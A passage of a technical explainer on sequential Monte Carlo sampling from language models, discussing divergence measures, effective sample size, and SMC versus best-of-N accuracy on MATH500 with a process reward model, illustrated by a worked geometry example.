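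A second experiment kept the scores exact and varied the coverage by making the styled prompt the target and the plain prompt the base model. The constant C, defined by the maximum of a log ratio, was too large to compute, so the experiment used the average of that log ratio instead, which is KL(σ‖p0) per token. This average also correlated clearly with the error. In a third experiment, the error fell as the number of particles rose from 2 to 128, and SMC did better than both best-of-N and a version without resampling.

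These correlations support the choice of quantities but not the bound itself. Golowich and colleagues report that the χ² values in these experiments were far larger than the number of particles, so the bound was always far above 1. The filters still used the scores effectively. The paper lists guarantees based on weaker measures of divergence as an open problem.

They measured the scores' accuracy with KL divergence because the ratios needed to estimate χ² varied too much. For example, suppose the log of σ_h/σ̂_h is Gaussian over target draws and the KL divergence is 10 nats. An estimate of the KL from a thousand target draws has a standard error of 0.14 nats. The χ² divergence is about 4.85 × 10⁸, but half of it comes from ratios above a threshold that only about one target draw in 260,000 exceeds. A typical sample of a thousand would therefore give an estimate of about 8% of the true χ².

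ESS has the same problem, because ESS/N converges to 1/(1 + χ²). Golowich and colleagues could not estimate χ² even with exact target draws and exact ratios, and a user who computes ESS has neither. In the Gaussian example, half of the mean squared weight comes from weights so large that only about one draw in 5 × 10¹⁸ from σ̂_h produces one. The computed ESS therefore doesn't estimate its own limit, and comparing two such values is little help in judging which sampler is closer to the target. Switching to KL, the divergence in Chatterjee and Diaconis's sample-size theorem, helps only someone with target draws, because the usual estimate from the sampler's own draws can't exceed log N.

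### Accuracy on mathematics problems

For the mathematics experiments, the target is the base model's distribution restricted to solutions with a correct answer. Golowich and colleagues combined a small Qwen2.5 model with a 7-billion-parameter PRM and ran both SMC with 32 particles and best-of-32 on each MATH500 problem, 100 times per method. Both methods returned the solution that the PRM scored highest. SMC was at least as accurate as best-of-32 on the vast majority of problems, and the pattern was similar on AIME problems. Earlier comparisons had reported averages over whole benchmarks, which could have hidden many problems on which SMC did worse. The two methods did not use equal computation, because SMC called the PRM after every block of up to 64 tokens, or at least 32 times for a solution of the maximum length, while best-of-32 needs one call per solution.

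They then varied the temperature of the PRM, which controls how sharply its scores separate good partial solutions from bad ones. On ten MATH500 problems, they compared an estimate of χ² with the accuracy of a randomly chosen final particle. A larger χ² often accompanied higher accuracy, although their theory suggests it should do harm. They suspect that sharper scores remove more incorrect partial solutions, along with some kinds of correct ones.

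An invented geometry problem shows how both can happen. The base model opens with coordinates 10% of the time, a classical proof 10% of the time and a muddled argument the other 80%. Coordinates and classical proofs each lead to a correct answer half the time, while muddled arguments do so one time in a thousand. The PRM scores coordinates at 0.8 and the other two openings at 0.4. Sharpening raises these scores to the tenth power. The table assumes that the filter weights only the opening and that the base model generates the rest of the solution.

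| | Base model | Plain scores | Sharpened scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate openings | 10% | 18% | 99% |
| Classical openings | 10% | 9% | 0.1% |
| Muddled openings | 80% | 73% | 0.8% |
| Correct answers | 10% | 14% | 50% |
| χ² from the target | 3.9 | 3.1 | 250 |
| Reverse KL, in nats | 3.4 | 2.9 | 0.7 |

Sharpening more than triples the accuracy but nearly eliminates classical proofs, which make up half of the target. This loss raises the χ² divergence eightyfold. The reverse KL falls because it mainly penalises the muddled openings.

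This difference may explain why Loula and colleagues found the opposite pattern. In their experiments, methods with outputs closer to the target generally also performed better, and correcting the weights improved both closeness and performance most for database queries. They measured closeness by reverse KL, which is lower for samplers that avoid bad texts. They also compared algorithms aimed at one fixed target, whereas Golowich and colleagues changed the scores. Wang and colleagues made a third kind of comparison, between runs, and linked a low minimum ESS to wrong answers.

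Accuracy gives a lower bound on the sampling error. Every text in this target is correct, so a sampler that returns a correct text with probability a has a total variation distance of at least 1 − a from the target. A filter with 40% accuracy is therefore at least 0.6 away. High accuracy does not guarantee a small error, because a filter that always returned the same correct coordinate solution would have 100% accuracy and a distance close to 1.

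That filter is ideal for someone who needs one correct answer. Golowich and colleagues suggest that a theory of such uses should require a sampler to cover only some part of the target rather than match all of it. A Stanford slide deck on *Reject, Resample, Repeat* includes the related question of whether developers could train PRMs directly for that goal. Neither idea would suit a search for every kind of harmful reply.
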